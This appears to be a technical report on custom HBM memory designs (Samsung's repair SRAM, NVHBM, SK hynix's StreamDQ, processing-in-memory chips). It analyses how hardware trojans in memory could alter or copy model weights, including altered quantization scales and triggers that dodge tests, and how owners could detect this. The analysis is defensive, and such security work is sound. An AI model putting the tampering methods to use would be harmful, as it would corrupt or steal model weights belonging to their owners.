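At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Samsung proposed adding a pool of SRAM (static random-access memory) to unused space on the base die, alongside the controller, ServeTheHome reports. SRAM is the fast memory used in processor caches, and logic processes are well suited to making it. Current stacks repair faulty cells with spare rows in the core dies, but these rows are few and inflexible. In Samsung's design, the base die would redirect any request for an address with a failed cell to the SRAM. All the channels could share the pool, and the redirection is fine-grained, so a small fault wouldn't have to use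 up an entire spare row.

Operators have good reason to want this repair feature, but it makes trojans harder to detect. The repair circuit must hold a list of addresses, compare each incoming request with the list, and return data from somewhere else when it finds a match. A trojan that replaced selected weights would need the same parts. Finding them in a base die therefore doesn't prove that a trojan is present, since a chip without a trojan would also have them if it included this feature.

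ServeTheHome gives no size for the SRAM. One megabyte could hold replacements for about a million 8-bit weights, or 0.0014% of a model with 70 billion. Small changes to the weights can alter a model's predictions, so even one megabyte could matter if someone filled it with wrong values.

An inspector would have to check what the list contains and who can change it. This is harder than comparing circuits with a design, because each stack has different faulty cells and therefore a different legitimate list. If the memory maker provides a way to switch the repair off, the inspector could still test individual entries by writing to the original DRAM cells and reading them back. Cells that work without errors under many conditions have no obvious reason to be on the list. A few such entries would be weak evidence of tampering, because some cells fail only when hot or after years of use, but a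 long list of healthy cells that all held weights would be hard to explain as ordinary repair.

If the maker fixed the repair list at the factory, it could give customers a record to compare with the finished part. Repair in the field is more useful to operators but harder to audit, because the list then normally gains new entries.

### Samsung's plans beyond the controller

The controller and the repair scheme belong to the first phase of a three-phase roadmap that Samsung presented in the same talk. Samsung says engineers are already porting conventional HBM controllers into its custom base dies, and that the extra heat is manageable. Heat is still likely to limit how much a base die can do. Samsung expects power density to rise from 0.5 watts per square millimetre in standard HBM4E to more than 2 in HBM5, and proposes a block to conduct heat away.

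In the second phase, Samsung would fill the remaining space with new functions, including sensors for temperature, voltage and ageing, and more self-test circuits. Processing elements would take over some of the accelerator's arithmetic, an idea related to SK hynix's proposal to convert weights in the base die as the accelerator reads them. Samsung would also connect external memory directly to the outer edge of the base die, mainly to store the KV cache for long conversations.

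That last function would give stolen weights a way out besides the accelerator and the test port, because a malicious circuit could copy them into memory outside the stack. An accomplice would still have to collect them, but external memory modules are easier to remove or tap than chips inside a package.

The third phase, called zHBM, stacks the DRAM and the accelerator vertically and removes the interposer. Samsung says this requires a single design and verification process for both. The accelerator's designer might then see more of the memory's design than it does today and could check it more thoroughly. But the wires between the two companies' chips, which an outsider can in principle probe today, would be inside the stack. Samsung gave no sign that zHBM is close to being a product.

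### Who controls a jointly designed chip

Custom HBM changes the memory business as much as the technology. Memory makers used to sell every customer the same part, but now they design some parts to a customer's order. This has led to two opposite views of what the change means for owners of model weights.

Moving the memory controller into the base die could reduce the memory maker's control, which should reassure anyone who distrusts that company. 박 (2026), in *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리…HBM도 '고객과 설계하는 시대'*, interviewed Yoon Ji-won, a researcher at the Korean university KAIST. Yoon says that memory makers still lead most of the work and that chip designers are at the stage of making requests. However, Yoon expects that memory makers could end up concentrating on core dies if customers come to design most of the base die's functions. The memory maker would then no longer choose the circuits that handle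 every weight, and under the reported TSMC arrangement it wouldn't manufacture them either. NVIDIA would know exactly how its controller should behave, and could run the same work on stacks from different makers to look for differences.

The memory maker would remain a trusted party, with more power than this suggests. It would handle the base dies between the foundry and final packaging. Altering a finished chip's transistors at that stage would be extremely difficult, but setting up its repairs and test modes is a normal part of the job. The memory maker would also still make the core dies, which store the weights.

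The other view is that custom HBM brings in more companies and leaves nobody able to review the whole chip. Yoon advises memory makers to clearly separate the area for a customer's circuits from the area for their own. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but each company may then see only part of the design. 郑 quotes a TrendForce analyst, Wang Yuqi, who expects memory makers and chip designers to develop custom base dies together, with TSMC as a possible manufacturer. A gap in the review would affect all the data in the stack.

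At least one company has a description of every transistor, because TSMC must receive the complete layout to manufacture the chip. But it is hard to tell from a layout what a circuit is for, and the foundry may not have the specifications it would need to distinguish an unwanted circuit from an unusual but legitimate one. Some company must also combine NVIDIA's and the memory maker's parts into the final design. That company is in the best position to review the whole design, but public accounts don't identify it.

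Which view is right depends largely on the accelerator. The reassuring view has some merit for the owner of a model that runs on NVIDIA's GPUs, who already trusts NVIDIA's memory controller and TSMC's manufacturing. NVHBM wouldn't require the owner to trust another company, and the memory maker would do less of the design. The owner would mainly lose the separation between the GPU and the base die, including any error checks that moved from one to the other.

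If a company with its own accelerator, such as Amazon, adopted NVHBM, it would replace a controller on its own chip with one that a competitor designed, inside a part that a third company stacks and tests. Amazon would then have to trust NVIDIA with model weights that never reach an NVIDIA GPU. It could demand design documents and test access as a condition of buying, and it has some bargaining power because, as Patel and colleagues report, it buys HBM directly from the makers instead of through design partners. A smaller company that got NVHBM through MediaTek would have less bargaining power.

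The owner of the weights may be a further step away from the controller's designer. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). If it later sold a chip with NVHBM in the same way, the buyer would depend on Amazon's assurances about a controller that Amazon didn't design. But a buyer who owns the hardware can send a sample to a laboratory, which a cloud customer can't.

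박 reports that AMD and Broadcom, which also design AI accelerators, may ask memory makers to use TSMC's processes too. If they do, switching to another brand of accelerator or memory would do little to protect an owner against a problem at TSMC.

### Marvell's and Meta's versions

NVIDIA wasn't the first to propose this design. *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026) calls NVHBM an NVIDIA-managed extension of existing custom HBM. Marvell (2024), which designs custom chips for cloud companies, announced a similar architecture in December 2024, with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as partners. Like NVHBM, it uses a faster serial link and moves some of the HBM support logic into the base die. Marvell claimed up to 70% lower interface power, up to 25% savings in chip area and room for up to 33% more HBM stacks. On its product page, *Custom HBM Compute Architecture*, Marvell also promises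 smaller HBM controllers.

Marvell tailors the interface to each customer's accelerator, while NVIDIA wants one standard implementation from several memory makers. A common design gives more customers a reason to examine the same controller and lets them compare results, but a single malicious change to NVIDIA's design could reach every accelerator that uses it. With Marvell's approach, a change to one customer's base die would affect only that customer, but few people outside the project would study the chip.

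Samsung is reportedly developing custom HBM4E for Meta under a third kind of arrangement. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Reportedly Developing Custom HBM4E for Meta, Plans 2nm Base Die Production* relays a report in the Korean outlet The Bell that the base die will include functions specific to Meta's AI chips, and that Samsung's foundry will make it on a 2 nm process. The Bell expects early custom base dies to contain HBM controllers and die-to-die links, but doesn't say whether Meta or Samsung will design the controller for this one.

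If the report is right, Meta would have fewer companies to vet than an NVHBM customer but would depend more heavily on Samsung. Samsung would make and test the whole stack, as it does for standard HBM4, but the base die could now contain the memory controller, which would otherwise be on Meta's side of the interface. Any independent check on Samsung's work during operation would have to come from Meta's own accelerator.

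## SK hynix's StreamDQ, a base die that converts weights as they are read

Even with the memory controller in the base die, as in NVHBM, a read should return the bits that the accelerator stored. *StreamDQ* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 proposal by ten SK hynix researchers, adds small circuits to a custom HBM base die that deliberately change what a read returns. The circuits convert compressed weights to a larger number format as the weights travel to the accelerator. The researchers simulated StreamDQ's performance and used design software to estimate the circuit's size and power, but they didn't make a chip.

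Operators often compress weights by quantization, which stores each weight as a small integer, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. A group of neighbouring weights, often 128 of them, shares a scale s and a zero point z. To recover a weight from its stored integer x, the accelerator computes:

weight = (x − z) · s

This step, called dequantization, is simple arithmetic, but GPUs do it inefficiently. Their tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, generally can't multiply a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit activation, so the slower general-purpose cores must convert the weights first. For the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, Jeong and colleagues found that conversion took up to 40% to 80% of inference time across batch sizes. Software can convert and multiply in one program, which leaves the tensor cores waiting, or in two, which requires writing the converted weights to HBM and reading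 them back.

### How a tagged read works

When an operator loads a model, privileged software gives the accelerator a table of the memory regions that hold quantized weights. Each entry contains a region's start address, its size and a 3-bit tag for the conversion it needs. The Llama model needs 224 entries, or 3.5 KB. The software also fills in tables in the base die that record where each layer's weights, scales and zero points begin.

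A read then goes through these steps:

1. The accelerator looks up the address in its table. If the address falls in a registered region, the accelerator attaches the tag to the read request.
2. A conversion block in the base die records the tag and passes the address to the memory controller.
3. The block subtracts the layer's start address and divides by the size of a group to find which group the weight belongs to. If that group's scale and zero point aren't already in its 4 KB buffer, it issues extra reads to fetch them.
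4. When the weights arrive from the core die, the block applies the formula and produces 16-bit numbers.
5. The base die sends these numbers to the accelerator as an ordinary reply. On an untagged read, it sends the stored bits unchanged.

Reading the scales and zero points adds little traffic. Each group of 128 4-bit weights takes up 512 bits, and its 16-bit scale and 4-bit zero point add 20 bits, or 3.76% of the total read. Each HBM channel has two pseudo-channels that transfer data independently, and each pseudo-channel has its own conversion block. StreamDQ therefore rearranges the model when it is loaded so that each group is in the same pseudo-channel as its scale.

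### Simulated gains

The researchers ran existing software for quantized models on an NVIDIA A100, an older GPU with five HBM2 stacks. For StreamDQ, they recorded 16-bit matrix multiplications, converted the recordings to use quantized weights, and ran them in a modified GPU simulator. They corrected the results based on how simulated 16-bit multiplications compared with measured ones.

In the best case, StreamDQ multiplied quantized weights by 16-bit activations 7.08 times faster than existing software and used 90.23% less energy. For complete inference runs, latency fell by up to 54.68% and text generation was up to 2.20 times faster. These gains are smaller because inference also includes other work. The researchers estimated them indirectly, by applying the simulated speedups to the share of time that the multiplications took on the real GPU. The energy figure is also uncertain, because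 the researchers' power model was off by 27% to 29% on average for 16-bit multiplication when compared with a real A100, although it was more accurate for larger matrices.

StreamDQ helps most when an operator processes many requests together. At batch sizes of four or fewer, the best existing software was slightly faster with 4-bit weights. Part of the reason is probably that memory speed limits small batches, and StreamDQ's converted weights take up four times as much of the link to the accelerator as 4-bit weights do.

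Each conversion block takes up 0.127 mm² and uses 0.355 watts on a 12 nm process, the same class as SK hynix's current HBM4 base die. The researchers' reference stack, an HBM3 design, has 16 channels and therefore 32 pseudo-channels:

32 × 0.127 mm² ≈ 4.06 mm²

32 × 0.355 W = 11.36 W

The blocks would cover 3.36% of a 121 mm² base die, but these totals are for HBM3 speeds. With each block processing 512 bits per cycle at 328 MHz, 32 blocks handle about 670 GB per second, while Samsung's HBM4 delivers nearly five times as much. At the same energy per bit, conversion at HBM4 speed would use about 56 watts per stack. The researchers expect newer logic processes to lower the power, and their thermal simulation showed only slight local warming, but the overhead for a fast HBM4 stack remains unclear.

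### Why the scales need protection

Suppose x = 11, z = 8 and s = 0.02. The weight is (11 − 8) × 0.02 = 0.06. Changing s to 0.03 would raise it to 0.09 and multiply every weight in the group of 128 by 1.5, whereas changing the stored integer x would affect only one weight.

| Change in memory | This weight becomes | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | None |
| Top bit of the 4-bit weight flips (11 → 3) | −0.10 | Only this weight changes |
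| Zero point rises from 8 to 9 | 0.04 | All 128 weights fall by 0.02 |
| Scale rises from 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.09 | All 128 weights grow by a factor of 1.5 |
| Top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point scale flips | About 3,930 | All 128 weights grow by a factor of 65,536 |

A 4-bit integer has only 16 possible values, which limits the damage from any change to it. A floating-point scale has a much wider range, so one flipped bit can ruin every weight in the group that shares it. In a model with 70 billion 4-bit weights, the scales take up about 1.1 GB and the weights 35 GB. A check that covered only the weights would miss the scales, which are about 3% of this data but determine the size of every weight. The scales therefore need at least as much protection as the weights.

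Experiments with other high-precision parameters support this. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that one random bit flip in the high-precision parameters of ResNet18, an image classifier, cut accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in the quantized parameters had a median effect of zero. Defences have concentrated on the weights. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reduces the harm from flipped weight bits by spreading out the influence of the most sensitive inputs, but its tests exclude scales. Liu and Chen also cite recent work showing that existing protections against targeted bit flips are insufficient for scales.

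Damage that spreads to several weights may be easier to notice. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) argues this for a format that generates several weights from one stored number, but doesn't test a detector. The argument is plausible for random faults, which often cause extreme values. It is weaker for deliberate changes, because an attacker could change the weights by a modest factor that leaves them looking normal.

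StreamDQ keeps recently used scales in the base die's buffers and uses tables to determine which scales apply to which weights, so protecting only the scales in the core dies isn't enough. A wrong table entry could give an entire layer the wrong scales even if every value in the DRAM were correct. The software that sets these tables therefore needs the same protection as the software that loads the weights.

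### Labels for the weights

With StreamDQ, a malicious circuit in the base die no longer has to infer which reads are for weights, because the tag identifies them and their number format. The tables give the start of each layer and the size of its groups. They don't describe what each layer does, but for a published architecture such as Llama, the order and size of the regions would probably be enough to work that out.

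StreamDQ also conflicts with encryption that keeps the weights secret from the memory maker. The base die must decrypt the weights before it can convert them, so the accelerator would have to share the key with the die.

### Stored weights and delivered weights

On a standard stack, an owner can check the weights by comparing their hash, a short value that almost certainly changes if any bit does, with a hash of what the memory returns. This doesn't work directly on StreamDQ's tagged reads, which return 16-bit numbers instead of the stored integers, so the hashes differ even if nobody has tampered with the chip. Other cryptographic checks computed over the stored bits have the same problem.

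The owner could use untagged reads for the comparison, but this would only test the stored copy. A malicious circuit could check each read for the tag and alter the results of tagged reads while returning the correct bits for every untagged one.

An owner could instead convert the whole model on a trusted machine and hash the converted weights. The owner would have to know the base die's rounding rules and copy them exactly, or an untampered chip would fail the test. StreamDQ rounds towards zero when it shortens a number, while GPUs normally round to the nearest value. For example, the common 16-bit format FP16 stores a scale of 0.02 as about 0.020004. With a zero point of 8, a stored integer of 13 then gives about 0.10002, which lies between the FP16 values 0.09998 and 0.10004. StreamDQ would return the lower value and a GPU would normally return the higher one.

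Even with matching rules, the test could miss a trojan with a rare trigger. A more elaborate trojan might detect the test because the accelerator was reading all the weights without using the KV cache.

### Recomputing a sample

A better check would use values that the base die delivers during real work. The accelerator could save the values returned by a small random sample of tagged reads. It would then fetch the same weights and scales with untagged reads, convert them itself and compare the results. StreamDQ's region table uses virtual addresses, so software could probably give the same memory a second, unregistered virtual address and read it without a tag. The untagged reads would have to bypass the accelerator's caches to reach the base die.

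Recomputing every weight would bring back the work that StreamDQ removes. If conversion takes 40% to 80% of inference time on a GPU, repeating it would add two-thirds to four times the time that the rest of inference takes. Checking one read in a thousand would reduce the addition to roughly 0.07% to 0.4% of that time, plus the time for the extra reads.

Sampling is good at catching constant tampering but poor at catching a trojan that activates only on a rare trigger. If a circuit altered one group on every pass through the model, a one-in-a-thousand sample would need about 1,000 passes on average to catch it, or around 11 seconds at the 94 passes per second calculated earlier for a 70-billion-weight model. A changed scale is easier to catch, because almost any weight in the group would reveal it. But if the circuit altered one group once a day, the same check would take nearly three years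 on average.

The untagged reads also come from the suspect base die, so a circuit that altered both results in the same way would pass the comparison. A hash of all the untagged reads could expose it, unless the circuit could tell the two checks apart. An untagged read straight after a tagged read of the same weights would be a strong clue that a comparison was under way, so the accelerator should wait a random time between the two. It could also compare the sample with a copy of the weights in the server's main memory, which would be slower but would take the reference values from outside the chip under test.

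The operator can also avoid the problem by leaving the tags off and converting the weights on the accelerator. At small batch sizes this would sacrifice almost no speed, because existing software is about as fast as StreamDQ. At large batch sizes it would give up most of the benefit of buying such a base die.

### Other computing base dies

*NOVA* (2026) divides proposed designs for computing in or near HBM into those with arithmetic inside the DRAM dies, those with arithmetic in the base die, and those that join the two kinds of die with denser connections than TSVs. *AMMA* (2026) notes that arithmetic in the base die takes no space from the memory cells.

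*TokenStack* (Li, Bian et al., 2026) proposes a base die that converts the KV cache but not the weights. Ordinary core dies store the weights, and separate dies with arithmetic units hold the most-used parts of the cache. When the base die moves less-used parts to the ordinary dies, it compresses them from 16 bits to 8 or 4, and reverses the conversion when it moves them back. In simulations, this design generated tokens 1.62 times as fast on average as AttAcc, an earlier design with arithmetic in memory. The new logic takes up only 1.53 mm² of the base die.

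With TokenStack, an owner could still check the returned weights against a hash, as on standard HBM. The cache is harder to check because the model creates it while running, so the owner has no original to compare it with. Compression also changes the values slightly, so a check would have to distinguish tampering from normal compression errors. Li and colleagues cite an average accuracy loss of 0.3% from this kind of compression.

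SK hynix's plans go beyond converting weights. In 2025, the company said that custom HBM would move certain computing functions from GPUs and other accelerators into the base die (SK hynix, 2025). Hoshik Kim, an SK hynix senior vice president and one of StreamDQ's authors, presented the idea at SEMICON Taiwan in September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix touts up to 5.15x inference gains with custom HBM*. The claimed inference gain of up to 5.15 times is hard to assess because *SK하이닉스, '계산하는 HBM' 꺼냈다…AI 추론 성능 최대 5.15배* (권, 2026) doesn't name the model or the system that SK hynix used for comparison. The figure matches none of StreamDQ's main results, so it may be for a base die that does more of the computing.

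Seven of StreamDQ's ten authors also worked on a design of that kind, described in *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the GPU with 16 custom HBM stacks for all text generation, while another machine processes the user's prompt. In their modelling, it generates text up to 4.65 times as fast as earlier accelerators. The design stores weights in 16 bits because flexible circuits fast enough to convert them would strain the base die's area and power limits.

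In another design, each base die multiplies the weights stored above it and sends only intermediate results to the other stacks. This avoids StreamDQ's conversion problem but makes the weights harder to check, because no separate accelerator receives them during generation. An outside check would have to test the results of the multiplication.

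## Samsung's processing-in-memory chips

In 2021, Samsung put arithmetic units inside the DRAM dies of an HBM2 stack, closer to the weights than logic in a base die can be. Samsung calls the design HBM-PIM or Aquabolt-XL. It multiplies weights beside the cells that store them, and the accelerator reads back only the results. Samsung built working stacks and ran neural networks on them, but HBM-PIM hasn't reached volume use. LPDDR5X-PIM, a newer chip for laptops and phones, is closer to the market.

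### Arithmetic units beside the banks

Samsung took its ordinary Aquabolt stack of eight core dies, replaced the bottom four with PIM dies, and left the other four unchanged. This reduced the risk and let Samsung compare the two kinds of memory in a single stack, according to *Samsung Demos In-Memory Processing* (Wheeler, 2021).

Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's New HBM2 Memory Has 1.2 TFLOPS of Embedded Processing Power* reports that each PIM die has 32 arithmetic units running at 300 MHz, and that making room for them halves the die's capacity. The stack has four ordinary 1 GB dies and four 0.5 GB PIM dies, so it holds 6 GB instead of 8 GB.

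Venieri, Park and colleagues (2026), in *AME-PIM*, describe what a unit contains. It sits at the point where data leave the banks and serves two neighbouring banks, one at a time. It has 16 multipliers and 16 adders for 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16), registers for inputs and running sums, and a buffer for 32 instructions. A bank delivers 32 bytes at a time, which is exactly 16 such numbers. The peak speed of the whole stack is:

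4 dies × 32 units × 16 lanes × 2 operations × 300 MHz ≈ 1.2 trillion operations per second

This is slow for an AI chip. *PIM-Potential*, a paper by Alsop, Aga and colleagues from AMD's research group, lists an AMD MI250 GPU at 45 trillion operations per second per HBM stack. HBM-PIM's advantage is bandwidth. By the paper's figures, its units can read 1,229 GB per second from the banks, compared with 307 GB per second over the stack's interface to the processor.

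A unit executes instructions only when the accelerator's memory controller issues ordinary read or write commands, one instruction per command, so HBM-PIM works with an unmodified controller. The unit's nine instructions add, multiply, move data, repeat a loop or stop, and none of them compares two numbers.

### Three operating modes

In single-bank mode, the stack behaves like normal HBM2. In all-bank mode, one command acts on eight of a pseudo-channel's 16 banks at once, which is useful for loading the same data or instructions everywhere. In all-bank-PIM mode, each command also makes all eight units in the pseudo-channel execute their next instruction.

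The controller changes the mode by sending a fixed sequence of standard DRAM commands that open and close certain reserved rows. Only the order and addresses of these commands have a special meaning.

Christ, Steiner and colleagues, who built a simulator of HBM-PIM, explain in *PIMSys* that in all-bank-PIM mode the memory switches off the circuits that drive the data bus, so a read returns nothing to the accelerator. On a write, the memory discards the data the accelerator sends and stores the processing unit's output instead. The effect of a command therefore depends on a setting inside the memory.

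### One matrix-vector product

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a matrix of weights by a vector of activations. Each number in the output is a dot product: the hardware multiplies each weight in one matrix row by the matching activation and adds up the products. Christ and colleagues describe how HBM-PIM does this. For a matrix with eight rows of 128 weights, the steps are:

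1. When software loads the model, it packs the weights into blocks of 16 and puts each matrix row in a different bank.
2. The accelerator writes the 128 activations to memory, with a copy for each unit.
3. It switches to all-bank mode and broadcasts a short program, called a microkernel, to the instruction buffers of all eight units.
4. It switches to all-bank-PIM mode. Eight commands copy the activations into eight registers in each unit.
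5. Each further read command gives the location of the next block of weights. Every unit multiplies its own 16 weights by the matching activations and adds the products to 16 running sums. Eight of these commands cover all 1,024 weights.
6. A write command stores the running sums in the banks.
7. The accelerator returns to single-bank mode, reads 16 partial sums for each matrix row and adds them together, because a unit has no instruction for adding across its 16 lanes.

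For a more realistic row of 4,096 weights, the accelerator would read 32 bytes of partial sums instead of 8,192 bytes of weights.

Memory controllers normally reorder reads for efficiency, which could pair a block of weights with the wrong activations. Samsung prevents this with address-aligned mode, in which the unit uses the address in the command to select a register. This pairs each block with the right activations, whatever order the reads arrive in.

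### The speedups of 2021

Samsung's engineers made the PIM dies on a 20 nm DRAM process and connected the stacks to an unmodified commercial processor. In the abstract of *Hardware Architecture and Software Stack for PIM Based on Commercial DRAM Technology*, published on Semiconductor Engineering, they report that operations limited by memory speed, such as matrix-vector products, ran 11.2 times faster and complete neural network applications ran 3.5 times faster. The system's energy efficiency improved by a factor of 3.2.

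These 2021 results use standard HBM2 as the baseline. The 11.2-fold gain exceeds the stack's increase in bandwidth, which is fourfold in Alsop and colleagues' figures and eightfold in Christ and colleagues', so part of the gain probably came from a baseline that used ordinary memory inefficiently. Kim, Kang and Kim, in *Aquabolt-XL HBM2-PIM, LPDDR5-PIM With In-Memory Processing, and AXDIMM With Acceleration Buffer*, later reported gains of 8.9 times for matrix-vector products and 3.5 times for speech recognition. In Christ and colleagues' simulator, matrix-vector products ran 9.0 times faster on average, but results for small neural networks ranged from 6.0 times faster to slower than without PIM.

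The units also handle large batches poorly. In each step, a unit takes in 16 weights and does 16 multiplications, so applying those weights to another user's activations takes another step. A GPU reads each weight once and uses it for the whole batch. With a fourfold advantage in bandwidth, HBM-PIM would therefore stop being faster at a batch of about four requests. Data centres often run much larger batches, which is probably one reason they haven't adopted HBM-PIM.

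It can also be hard for software to keep the units busy. Venieri and colleagues tested matrix-matrix multiplication on a real Aquabolt-XL and reached 59.4 operations per clock cycle on one pseudo-channel, about 23% of the theoretical peak of 256 for its eight units.

### SK hynix's AiM

SK hynix's Accelerator-in-Memory (AiM) applies the same idea to GDDR6, the memory on graphics cards. *PATTON* (2026) describes a channel with 16 banks, each with its own arithmetic unit, and a shared buffer that holds the activations. One command makes every unit multiply 16 weights by the same 16 activations. An open row holds enough weights for 64 of these commands. A final command reads one result from each unit, 32 bytes in total. The open rows across all 16 banks hold 32 KB of weights, so the controller can receive as little as a thousandth of the data used in the calculation.

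AiM adds its own commands, whereas HBM-PIM gives new meanings to standard ones, so a system using AiM needs a controller that supports the added commands. In 2023, SK hynix showed a proof of concept with two FPGAs (reprogrammable chips) and didn't appear to plan to sell the cards, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix AI Memory at Hot Chips 2023* (2023). At the CES trade show in January 2026, SK hynix was still presenting its AiMX accelerator card as a prototype.

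### LPDDR5X-PIM

LPDDR is the low-power DRAM found in phones and many laptops. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Samsung presented working LPDDR5X-PIM chips, which it called the industry's first LPDDR-based PIM device (Wang, 2026, *Hot Chips 2026*). Samsung's presenter argued that HBM may not always be the best choice as language models become smaller and more efficient (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 메모리 안에서 AI 연산…LPDDR5X-PIM 성능 공개*).

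The LPDDR5X-PIM chip keeps the standard package and works with a conventional memory controller. ServeTheHome's *Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives its internal bandwidth as 614 GB per second, eight times the bandwidth of its interface. It supports 15 combinations of number formats, including 4-bit integer weights, whereas HBM-PIM's units handle only FP16. The order of operations is similar to HBM-PIM's. The processor broadcasts activations to the units, triggers the multiplications with read commands, has the results written to the DRAM banks, and returns the memory to single-bank mode to collect them.

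Samsung tested the chip with its own AI accelerator for small devices, running the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1:

| Measurement | Ordinary LPDDR5X | LPDDR5X-PIM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the complete run | 12.3 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 2.28 times |
| Text generation | 27.0 tokens per second | 81.3 tokens per second | 3.01 times |

These results come from real chips, but Samsung ran the test itself, using one model and a short context of 320 tokens. The gain in text generation is well below the eightfold gain in bandwidth, probably because PIM speeds up only part of the work.

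### From prototypes to products

In February 2021, Samsung said that AI companies were already trying HBM-PIM in their accelerators and that it expected to complete validation by mid-year. In August, it announced the first successful integration of the memory, which was still experimental, into a commercial accelerator system, made by Xilinx.

Venieri and colleagues call Aquabolt-XL a commercial platform, while *RED-PIM* (2026) calls it a prototype. Samsung's own timeline at Hot Chips 2026 supports calling it a prototype, since it lists the stack as a proof of concept from 2021 and uses "productization" only for LPDDR5X-PIM.

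Samsung's PIM may first reach the market in laptops. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 4nm GAIA Could Mark First PIM Commercialization in AI PCs* (2026) relays a ZDNet Korea report that Samsung is developing a PC chip called GAIA to work with LPDDR5X-PIM. Samsung has reportedly given prototypes to Lenovo and HP, and mass production could begin in 2027. GAIA could well be the first mass-market AI product with PIM from a large memory maker. The report says it could be the first commercial use of PIM, but UPMEM, a smaller company, had already released memory modules with simple processors beside the DRAM banks.

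JEDEC is also writing a standard for LPDDR6-PIM. In an April 2026 press release, reproduced in Wccftech's *JEDEC Previews LPDDR6 Memory With SOCAMM2 Modules & 512 GB Capacities*, it said the standard was nearing completion and would serve inference in data centres as well as on small devices. The standard was still not final four months later.

ServeTheHome points out that a memory maker has more leverage over its customers when it also controls the computing, and that customers need a standard so they can buy from someone else. A standard could also help customers check their memory, because they could run the same calculation on compatible chips from two makers and investigate any difference. For this to work well, the standard would have to specify how the chips round their results.

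### Logic that only the memory maker handles

HBM-PIM's arithmetic units are in the core dies, whereas StreamDQ's conversion circuits would be in the base die, which a foundry or a customer could help produce. Samsung designed the arithmetic units, manufactured them on its own DRAM process and stacked the finished dies, so no outside foundry or chip designer needed the layout.

For an owner of model weights, this removes the risk of tampering by a foundry but makes the memory maker harder to check. SK hynix can check TSMC's work against its own design, but only Samsung, the company under suspicion, has the full design of HBM-PIM. An accelerator designer that inspected every circuit in a custom base die would learn nothing about arithmetic units in the dies above it.

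Customers can write or review the microkernel, the program that the accelerator loads into the processing units. Samsung supplies development tools for LPDDR5X-PIM, but customers can inspect the tools' output. Control over the software doesn't help if the circuits execute a correct program incorrectly.

### Correct weights, wrong sum

Suppose a matrix row contains three weights, 2, −1 and 3, and the activations are 4, 5 and 1. The dot product is:

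2 × 4 + (−1) × 5 + 3 × 1 = 6

With ordinary memory, the accelerator receives the three weights and calculates the 6 itself, whereas with PIM it receives only the 6, or a few partial sums that add up to it.

If a malicious circuit makes the arithmetic unit use 3 in place of the first weight, the result becomes 10. The DRAM cells still hold 2, −1 and 3, so if the owner reads them back in single-bank mode and compares their hash with the original, the hashes match. The check correctly confirms that the stored weights are unchanged, but it doesn't test the arithmetic that produces the model's answer.

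The sum doesn't reveal the weights either. The weights 1, 0 and 2 would also give 6 with these activations, so a correct result doesn't prove that the unit used the right weights.

An owner could test the arithmetic path directly by sending activations of 1, 0 and 0, which make the unit return the first weight as it actually used it. Similar inputs reveal the other weights. This would catch a circuit that always changes the same weight. But inputs that are almost all zeros are unusual in real work, and a trojan with a rare trigger could stay inactive throughout the test. The owner therefore also needs to check results from real requests. Cryptographers and computer scientists have developed ways to do this without repeating the whole calculation.

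As with StreamDQ, the simplest check is to recompute a random sample, which can miss rare changes. The accelerator reads one matrix row in single-bank mode, calculates the dot product and compares it with the unit's result. Each check covers every weight in the row that is multiplied by a nonzero activation.

Rounding complicates the comparison. HBM-PIM keeps its running sums in FP16, which can't represent every whole number above 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice, with rounding after each addition, gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Two chips without Trojans can therefore produce different totals if they add the same products in a different order. The accelerator must either copy the unit's order and rounding exactly or tolerate small differences, and an attacker could hide small changes within that tolerance.

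Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because integer sums are exact in any order, as long as they don't overflow. Samsung's Llama test on LPDDR5X-PIM used 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and 32-bit results, and 32 bits are more than enough for a dot product of this kind. Any difference from a recomputed result would then mean a fault or tampering.

### What has to be right

In HBM-PIM, weight integrity depends on more than the storage cells, and a correct result depends on several other parts too:

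| Part of the calculation | Where it is | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | DRAM banks | The unit multiplies by the wrong numbers |
| Activations | DRAM banks, then the unit's registers | Correct weights act on the wrong input |
| Instructions | A buffer in each unit | The unit skips a step, repeats it or uses the wrong register |
| Arithmetic | Multipliers and adders | Correct numbers give a wrong sum |
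| Mode switching | Control circuits in the PIM die | A command computes when it should read, or writes to eight banks instead of one |

Partial sums also go back into the DRAM before the accelerator reads them, so they can change there after a correct calculation.

Ordinary error correction covers little of this, because the accelerator does the checking and the weights used in a PIM calculation never leave the core die to reach it. Samsung had to turn off error correction for its HBM-PIM demonstration but said future versions could include it, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung HBM2-PIM and Aquabolt-XL at Hot Chips 33*. Correction circuits inside the PIM die would protect against accidental bit flips but give no assurance against tampering by the memory maker, which would also have designed those circuits.

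Like StreamDQ, PIM conflicts with encryption that hides the weights from the memory maker. The PIM unit also receives the activations, which depend on the user's input, so a malicious circuit in the unit could observe both the weights and the activations.

### Attacks that need only software

Some attacks on PIM work on chips nobody has tampered with. Kanellopoulos, Bostancı and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifying Main Memory-Based Timing Covert and Side Channels using Processing-in-Memory Operations*, studied what one program can learn by timing its own memory accesses. In their measurements, reading from a DRAM row that was already open was 74 processor cycles faster than reading from another row in the same bank. A program can use this difference to infer which rows another program has just used.

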